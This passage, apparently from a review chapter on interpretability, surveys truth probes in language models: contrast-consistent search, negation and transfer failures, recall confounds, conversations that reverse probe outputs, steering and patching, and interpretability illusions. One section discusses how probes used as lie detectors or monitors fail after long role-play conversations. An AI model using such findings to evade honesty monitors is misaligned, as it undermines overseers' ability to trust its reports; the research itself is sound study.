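One response is to look for a truth direction without using labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one member of each pair is true, so CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two members opposite truth values.

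The two members also differ in their last word, which would be an easy thing for a probe to find. To hide it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then assigns each member a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training makes the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

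confidence loss = [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss penalizes a probe that achieves this by answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to the cat pair, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both gives a higher total of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

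CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment that balanced their two possible answers, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. The most suggestive result came from beginning the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to recover the model's knowledge even when the context led the model to answer wrongly.

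The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both labellings against the correct answers and kept the better one. The lowest possible accuracy is therefore 50%.

When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30B, the loss was low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they report, the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. In one of these layers, it gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, although about half of each were true. The detailed results come from a small non-linear probe. A linear probe would struggle to separate the two groups this cleanly, because CCS first subtracts each group's average activation, which gives any linear score the same mean in both groups.

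Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem lies in the loss itself. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its losses are

consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

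confidence loss = [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0

This probe classifies questions by their letter count and has the lowest possible loss. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way and has exactly the same loss as the original probe.

The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training might still favour probes that track truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. Two simpler unsupervised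 methods predicted it nearly as well.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a reviewer called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. CCS then tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. When another prompt described Alice's general outlook without giving her answer, nearly half the probes still predicted what she would say about the relevant examples. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt stated her opinion more emphatically.

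These experiments add a distracting feature on purpose, so they don't show how often ordinary datasets contain one. But they undermine the argument that consistency under negation is unique to truth. CCS finds whatever feature divides the pairs most prominently, and the method doesn't guarantee that this feature is the model's knowledge.

### Where negation stops being a problem

The layer-by-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues trained shed light on the negation failures. The researchers wrote nine tasks that need increasing amounts of work, and ran them on two Llama and two Gemma models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters:

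| Task | What judging the statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany |
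| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Of six listed cities, exactly two are in Germany and one is in Greece |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on F0 was already nearly perfect on new F0 statements at layer 4. On the negated statements of F1, its AUROC was near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. By the middle layers, it also classified F1 well, without any training on negations.

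Poulis and colleagues explain the change with two directions. The polarity direction separates true from false in affirmative statements and reverses the order in negated ones, so for these city statements it tracks whether the city and country go together. The general direction separates true from false in both kinds of statement. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounts for more than the polarity direction.

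This suggests that the model retrieves the association first and applies "not" a few layers later. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12 and described truth as occupying a two-dimensional space made up of both directions. But Poulis and colleagues argue that this space is a passing stage in the computation.

But depth can't explain all the negation failures. Levinstein and Herrmann still found them when probing layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. Their model was older, their facts were more varied than city locations, and their probes were non-linear. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment here separates their effects.

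Probes transfer poorly to harder tasks at every layer. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 has an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 reaches 0.82. So the truth of F4 statements is decodable, but along a different direction. The drop appears as soon as the list grows from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can check each one without really counting, which is probably why F3 behaves like F2.

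In arithmetic, too, a probe trained on problems with one operation transfers poorly to problems with two, and worse to problems with three. Even a probe trained on two operations stays below 0.65 on three. All four models show the same broad limit on harder factual tasks.

It isn't clear that these failures reveal anything about truth directions. The wrong answers in the arithmetic tasks are within 10 of the right ones, and a model this small may be unable to tell them apart while reading the equation. If so, there is no judgement of truth for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could answer the questions, and their harder statements are also longer.

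### Asking the model to judge

Probe results also depend on the wording around a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the simple factual tasks, the directions from the two set-ups were nearly at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy on the new prompts. The loss was sharp at some layers for F0 and F1, and more consistent for the counting tasks.

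The question also improved transfer between tasks. Without it, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual tasks F0 to F2 at layer 25, while a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly. With the question, the one-step probe reached 1.0 and the two-step probe 0.96. In the Gemma models, the question instead improved transfer from the counting tasks to F0–F2.

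In control experiments, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Putting a nonsense sentence or "Read the following sentence" in place of the question shifted the directions less and didn't improve transfer. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer" gave directions close to those for bare statements. The full effect therefore needs both the question and the cue to answer it. After that cue, the model is about to say whether the statement is correct, so the probe may partly be detecting the coming answer, which matches the truth when the model answers truthfully.

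### Recall can look like truth

Truth also tends to coincide with recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, published in the Findings of the ACL conference in July 2026, separates them by dividing a model's errors into two kinds. A model that knows nothing about a person may still guess a birthplace. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may say that he was born there. The second answer is also false, but to produce it the model draws on something it has learned about Obama.

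The researchers gave a Llama and a Mistral model prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and collected 12,293 answers from each. They stopped later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

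They trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| What the classifier used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The second column is not strong evidence that the model knows when it is wrong, because page views (last row) do nearly as well as the probe and contain no information about the answer. Among the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among the least popular, 94% were unassociated errors. This pattern fits the earlier suggestion that such probes may be detecting recall.

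Correct answers and associated errors resemble each other partly by definition, because the researchers selected errors that depend strongly on the name. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* addresses this by altering activations at other points in the network, where the two again behave alike. Still, the activations seem to contain some information about correctness, not only recall. An AUROC of 0.69 on balanced data is well above chance, and the answer's probability gets only 0.49.

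The difference also affects training. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to decline when it would have given an unassociated error, it declined on 82% of new cases of that kind. After the same training on associated errors, it declined on only 33% of new ones. These tests concern answers the model produced, and a probe might do better or worse on statements the model only reads.

### Probes that carry over better

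Some transfer failures come from narrow training data. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one task failed on others, but training on more than 40 datasets improved the results. In a varied training set, fewer other properties coincide with truth throughout.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* uses medical questions for a more controlled test that changes one thing at a time. The researchers took 500 questions from a US medical exam dataset and had a language model rewrite each, with one right and one wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet writing. They trained probes on the textbook version and tested them in four models on facts the probes had not seen.

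| Change from the training material | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.10 |
| A second exam collection, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| A third exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The starting AUROC was 0.78, so a drop of 0.10 leaves a useful signal. The style result held when a different language model did the rewriting. Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered about 0.06 of the drop. On 84 questions from real patients, the probes for the two larger models scored 0.70 and 0.68, while those for the two smaller models scored 0.61 and 0.54.

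This is decent evidence that the probes follow more than textbook phrasing. The difference between the drop from changing style and the drop from changing dataset is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers chose the best layer for each style using its test questions. Other ways of choosing the layer give a style drop of 0.08 to 0.16, which can exceed the drop on MMLU-medical. The probes fail on MedMCQA, where the drop is larger than any of these. Rewriting its questions in the format of the training set made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561), so the researchers suspect the cause is how its wrong answers were written. The probes also tended to reject correct statements that contained a negation.

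A newer approach tries to remove shortcuts by changing the labels. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, collected answers from three small models and added the word "True" or "False" after each one. The probe had to predict whether the added word was right. Correct answers appear equally often with each word, and so do wrong ones. So neither the added word nor the answer's length can predict the label by itself, even if correct answers are usually shorter.

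The balanced probes were trained on one quiz dataset, TriviaQA, and tested on two others without retraining. Their AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. Conventional probes, trained to label answers as right or wrong, did better on TriviaQA in two of the three models, but the balanced probes scored higher in five of six comparisons on the new datasets. For Gemma on PopQA, the balanced probe scored 0.65 and the conventional probe 0.54. One would expect this pattern if conventional probes had relied on quirks of TriviaQA.

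The balancing still doesn't rule out answer length as a cue. If correct answers tend to be shorter, a probe could accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones, and score above chance without any information about correctness. The small neural networks that Bhandari and colleagues trained can combine two separate features in this way, although a linear probe can't. They acknowledge this possibility, and it might also explain some of the 0.05 to 0.10 by which these networks beat the best linear probe on TriviaQA. Their two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not fully explain the better transfer.

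In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic true–false datasets for two open models. They partly confirmed the earlier findings, but found that getting truth probes to transfer to datasets the models wrote themselves was still difficult.

### When a conversation reverses the probe

The experiments described so far changed the statements but kept the model's situation much the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed what came before them in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B. They followed each yes-or-no question with "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and trained a linear probe on the activation at that word to recognise the factual answer.

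They measured the outcome with a margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all the questions. The margin is positive when the probe favours the factual answers and negative when it favours the false ones.

In the first test, a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers, and two examples followed. The probe's margin on new science questions turned negative, as did the margin of a similar probe for ethical and unethical answers. The model's accuracy on general facts also dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the simplest explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer expected in the conversation, which in ordinary conversations is the factual one.

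Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on data that included opposite-day examples. The labels in these examples still marked what was actually factual, so the probe needed a direction that worked whether or not the conversation called for false answers. Every later probe of this kind was trained the same way.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced, as though it had. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declared itself a god. The probe still favoured the factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the margin turned negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

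| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The answer key for consciousness counts a denial of subjective experience as factual, which philosophers might dispute. The chakras conversation is therefore the better test, and its result is at least as stark.

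The probe reversed again when the researchers repeated only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal didn't depend on the replay. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. The researchers reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3-14B, but that model was too inaccurate on the consciousness questions for the longer tests. CCS did even worse, with many of its probes falling below chance after a conversation, even on general facts.

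Stories framed as fiction moved the margins far less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margins. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model reading it, moved them somewhat more.

These results are a problem for using probes as lie detectors. A monitor trained on short prompts would have classified the false claims about chakras as factual by the end of the conversation. Steering the model along a related direction could also have the opposite effect after that conversation. However, the researchers used only a small number of conversations and chose dramatic ones, so we don't know how often ordinary use would reverse a probe's output.

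### A changed belief or a changed role

One reading is that the conversation changed what the model believes, so that it represented a claim about chakras as false at the start and as true by the end, and the probe correctly detected the change. The other reading is that the model is playing a character and the probe tracks what that character would assert. In that case, information about what is actually true may remain elsewhere in the model's activations.

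Lampinen and colleagues favour the second reading. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A belief would be unlikely to reverse every time the speaker changed. In another test, they added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user told the model it was being evaluated and the model criticised its earlier replies. The scores moved a good way back towards the factual answers, but not all the way.

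Other parts of their case are weaker. They point out that a replayed conversation works about as well as a real one, but a system that updates its beliefs from its context might also take a replayed conversation as evidence. The stories differ from the conversations in both content and framing, so either could have caused the smaller shift.

A cleaner test would present the same claims about chakras as the model's own earlier words, the user's opinion, a passage from a novel and a report of convincing experiments. If the probe tracks a role, its scores should shift most when the claims appear as the model's own words, but if it tracks belief, they should depend more on the quality of the evidence than on the speaker.

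Researchers could also test whether the model still represents the facts while playing a role, as the role-playing interpretation implies. They would train a probe on factual and false answers given in many roles, then test it on new roles. If the probe still picked out the factual answers, that would show that the model can play a character without losing track of the facts. Retraining on opposite day was a small version of this test, with only one kind of reversal, and the retrained probe didn't generalize. Failure with many roles would be less informative than success, since a different kind of probe might succeed.

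A third test would look at answers that the script doesn't supply. After the chakras conversation, the model could be given a practical medical problem whose solution depends on whether chakras exist. If the model's belief had changed, its solution should reflect that, and so should its related answers, though how many of them depends on how coherent beliefs must be, which is a philosophical question. A model that was only playing a role might drop the claim once the task no longer called for the character.

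In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues expected that more sophisticated searches for a model's knowledge would still sometimes find the knowledge of a character the model was simulating. Their character, Alice, was a third person whose opinion appeared in the prompt. In the chakras conversation, the character is the assistant itself, so it is much harder to say whose view the probe has found.

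## Evidence that a model uses what a probe reads

A probe that has passed the controls and transfer tests probably tracks truth rather than sentence length or familiarity. The model still might not use that information, because a probe can put weight on any entry of an activation, including entries that don't affect later layers.

A probe can read information that the model does not use. For example, a model might compute its answer from only the first of an activation's two entries. If the second entry is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, a probe can use it to tell them apart perfectly, but changing that entry would not change the model's answer.

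A model's activations can contain information the model doesn't use, because training need not remove it. Belinkov describes a 2021 experiment in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property of the sentences never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

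### Three ways to edit an activation

The three common edits use a direction *v* of length 1. The dot product *h*·*v* measures how far an activation *h* lies along that direction.

**Removal**, also called ablation by projection, subtracts everything that lies along *v*:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Let *v* be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a true statement has the activation (5, 0) and a false one has (1, −2). Their scores along *v* are 3 and −1. Removing *v* gives

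true: (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

false: (1, −2) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

Both activations now score 0 along *v*, so the original probe can't separate them. A new probe still could, because they score 4 and 2 along the direction (0.8, −0.6). Some methods therefore train a new probe after each removal and continue until no linear probe works.

**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, h′ = h + αv. With α = 4, the false statement's activation becomes (3.4, 1.2), which scores 3, the same as the true statement.

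**Swapping**, or activation patching, uses two inputs. Researchers save an activation while the model processes input A, then insert it at the same place while the model processes input B. They can replace the whole activation, or only the part along *v*:

h′ = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

If A is the true statement and B the false one, the term in brackets is 3 − (−1) = 4, so this swap gives the same result as steering with α = 4. Unlike in steering, the size of the change comes from a real input.

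### Removing grammar from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used repeated removal in an early test of whether models use what probes find. It removed six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's final activations, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before the removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, a high figure because the word was visible in the input.

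| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 13% | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Coarse part of speech | 32% | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity type | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
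| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

In the last two rows, probes were about 25 points more accurate at identifying phrase boundaries than guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may have used it in earlier layers but seems not to use it by the final one. When BERT could not see the word, removing the phrase-boundary information lowered its accuracy by only about one point.

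Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage done by removing the property it reads, but this result depends on using raw accuracy. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common label gives a rank correlation of 0.77. Neither correlation means much with only six properties, so the evidence that a model may not use what a probe can decode comes mainly from the result for phrase boundaries.

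The damage also rises with every increase in the number of directions removed. Removing hundreds of directions hurts the model whatever they carry, so the targeted removal has to be compared with the random removal in the last column. For coarse parts of speech, the targeted removal did far more damage than the random one. For grammatical relations there was little difference, probably because the method removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its final step, accuracy for grammatical relations recovered to only 74%, which suggests that the removal had destroyed other information too.

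Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. This time, with the original method, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases. They also tried two more precise methods, which remove roughly one direction per label. Mean projection, which finds its directions from averages, left accuracy at 79% for grammatical relations, 65% for detailed parts of speech and 87% for coarse ones. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 94% in each case.

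BERT therefore seems to use these properties, but the original method greatly overestimated how much. The apparent performance loss from removing grammatical relations was 87 points with the original method, 15 with mean projection, and 7 with LEACE.

### Making a model label false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark used both swapping and steering to test truth directions. They first gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples and asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied the activations from that run into the original run one at a time.

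Activations in three places shifted the answer towards TRUE. Those over the city's name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the third group, over the statement's last word and full stop, encodes a judgement of whether the statement is true, so they trained their probes there.

In the steering experiment, the model labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." The researchers added a probe's direction to the third group of activations when the statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one.

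They measured the outcome by the model's probability of TRUE minus its probability of FALSE. For false statements,

effect = (difference after the edit − difference before) / (difference for true statements − difference before)

If the difference is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the edit raises it to 0.42 for false statements, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the edit makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true statements TRUE.

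| Where the direction came from | Recipe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" statements | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
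| "Larger than" statements | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

These effects are large, and they carry over from cities or numbers to Spanish vocabulary. A direction that captured only something about geography would be unlikely to carry over this way.

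The fifth row complicates this reading. Its direction comes from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, so it is unrelated to truth by design. It still moved the smaller model's answers 70% of the way from false to true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated on these vocabulary statements (r = 0.95), but they list the strength of the result among the questions they couldn't answer. Probes trained on likely text do worse than chance on some other datasets, so a direction can change a model's TRUE/FALSE answers without being a good guide to truth.

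The comparison between recipes is also uneven, because the scaling rule always makes the difference-of-means edit at least as large as the logistic regression edit. In the toy case from the first section, the two edits would be (3, 0) and (1.5, −1.5), with lengths of 3 and about 2.1. Some of the advantage of the difference of means may therefore come from a larger edit rather than a better direction.

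### Steering that fails or backfires

Later work suggests steering is less dependable. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues as an example of a common pattern in which a linear probe is accurate but steering along its direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a direction has the same effect throughout a conversation. They trained a probe on the token just before Gemma 3 answers a yes-or-no question, to predict whether the factual answer is "Yes". With no earlier conversation, steering along the probe's direction made the model more inclined to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the conversation in which the model declared itself a god, the same steering made it more inclined to answer "No". The effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works as expected in one long conversation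 may not in another.

This direction shifted the answers to true and false questions alike, so it looks more like a tendency to say "Yes" than a judgement about each question. It also differs from the direction behind the main results, which was read after the answer.

### What to compare an edit with

Some edits change a model's output only because they damage the model. Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect any edit of that size would produce. This test is easy to pass, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 in magnitude with any chosen direction. A direction for another real property, such as the one for likely text that Marks and Tegmark used, is a harder comparison.

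Researchers should also try a range of steering strengths. In the two-dimensional example, steering with α = 4 covers the gap between the true statement and the false one. With α = 40, the false statement's activation would land at (25, 30), far from both. An effect that grows steadily within the natural range is more informative than one that appears only at extreme strengths. Researchers who test only one strength can also miss an effect.

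An edit meant to change a model's judgement of truth might instead make the word "TRUE" more likely everywhere. Researchers can check this by having the model answer with letters, where A means false and B means true in some prompts and the reverse in others. They should also check that the model can still do unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or completing ordinary sentences, to see how specific the edit is.

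Finally, researchers should measure the effect on new prompts. This matters most when they use an optimiser to find the direction that changes the output most, because that direction may work only on the training prompts.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Even an edit with a strong effect on new prompts can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that has only three hidden values. Given a number *x*, it computes the hidden values (x, 0, x) and then the output

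y = 0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third) = x

The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose we swap along the direction that combines the first two values equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), a state that no input could produce, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first value supplied the difference between the two runs, and the second supplied the effect on the output. Because the result matches the network's output for an input of 5, the direction misleadingly appears to carry the input.

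Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model uses information about the order of the names to add Mary, the name that has appeared only once. The researchers searched for a direction carrying this information in two places: inside the step of layer 8 that transforms each vector separately, and in the full activation after that layer. They swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

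| What they swapped | Inside the layer-8 step | Full activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the right-hand column, the effect survives without the disconnected part, and swapping everything works about as well, as we'd expect if the direction carries the information. Inside the layer-8 step, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping everything there has no useful effect. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing that step's weights with random ones.

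The researchers got a similar result with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the model's answer about facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next step, so even good directions will often have a disconnected part. They see the results as facts about the network's geometry that a method should be able to find.

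Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the three-value network, the third value plainly carries the input. But when they remove the disconnected part of that direction and repeat the swap, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation uses the shortened direction left after the removal. Makelov and colleagues' swapping formula requires a direction of length 1. Restoring that length brings the output back to 5, but it does the same for the misleading direction, so the test can't separate the faithful direction from the misleading one in this network, with or without the restored length. Makelov and colleagues accept that these labels are artificial here, because describing the hidden values in different coordinates can make the misleading direction the faithful one. They think this argument is much less plausible for GPT-2,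 where the new coordinates would have to mix separate parts of the model.

The two groups also disagree about whether the effect in GPT-2 is large enough to matter. The direction inside the layer-8 step made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that an effect this small matters, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer and three effects of this size together would change it.

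Wu and colleagues make the stronger argument about factual recall. Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may do no more than insert one particular answer. The names experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects and wording.

An edit that opens a new route to the output shows what the model can be made to do, but a claim that the model uses a signal is about the route it normally takes. Swapping the entire activation at the same place is a helpful check, but it isn't decisive. Two signals there could normally cancel out, so swapping both might change nothing even though swapping only one reveals a real effect.

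### When removal does nothing

A model may use a property even if removing it doesn't change the model's answer. Suppose a model computes its answer from the larger of two entries, and both hold the same signal. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the signal. Removing both would show that the model depends on them.

Real networks have such backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for one that researchers have disabled. Some of these parts are nearly inactive until then. Projection may also leave behind a non-linear version of the property that later layers can use. So the phrase-boundary result in BERT is good evidence that the model didn't need the removed directions, but weaker evidence that it didn't use phrase boundaries at all.

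### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

To show more than that a direction matters, some researchers propose an algorithm, such as "find the repeated name, then give the other one", and look for a map from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by translating the activations from two inputs into these variables, swapping one variable's value between the inputs, translating back and letting the model continue. The map passes if the model then gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

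Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because under fairly weak assumptions such a map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can use those differences to identify each input and arrange for the output the algorithm requires, so the match can come from the map rather than from the network's own computation.

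They also found such maps in practice. On the task with the two names, their maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained language models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. The maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so a map's simplicity may be evidence of what a model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

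Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, and the edits described earlier in this section are all linear. But the restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, and there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Linear methods can also produce false positives, since Makelov and colleagues' search succeeded even with random weights in the layer-8 step. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would help show how much of a success comes from the search itself.

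### From a changed answer to a belief

A successful intervention is evidence that a specific edit changes a specific output on a specific set of prompts. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that adding a certain direction to certain activations in LLaMA-2-13B makes the model more likely to label false statements about Spanish vocabulary as TRUE.

If the unedited model labels "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" TRUE, the experiment is not evidence that it did so because it believes *carne* means meat. The researchers applied the same direction to every statement, so the edit contains nothing about *carne*. To connect the answer to this belief, they would need to change only the model's information about that word and see whether the answer changed.

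The likely-text direction also changed the model's answers, so by the same reasoning we could say the model labelled the statement TRUE because the sentence seemed likely. To separate these explanations, we need statements whose truth doesn't match their likelihood, such as "The city of Paris is not in France."

The steering experiment shows that the kind of change the researchers chose can affect the model's answer, but not that the same signal determined the answer when nobody intervened. Swapping activations between the Chicago and Toronto statements comes closer to showing this, because both activations came from real inputs. However, the swap also transfers everything else that differs between the two statements.

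Finally, the experiment measured only one kind of output, the TRUE/FALSE label. If a person believes that *carne* means meat, we expect the belief to affect how they translate a menu or order for a vegetarian friend, as well as whether they mark a sentence true or false. Marks and Tegmark's edit might also change how the model translates a menu, or it might affect only the label. How widely a signal must influence behaviour before it counts as a belief is partly a philosophical question.

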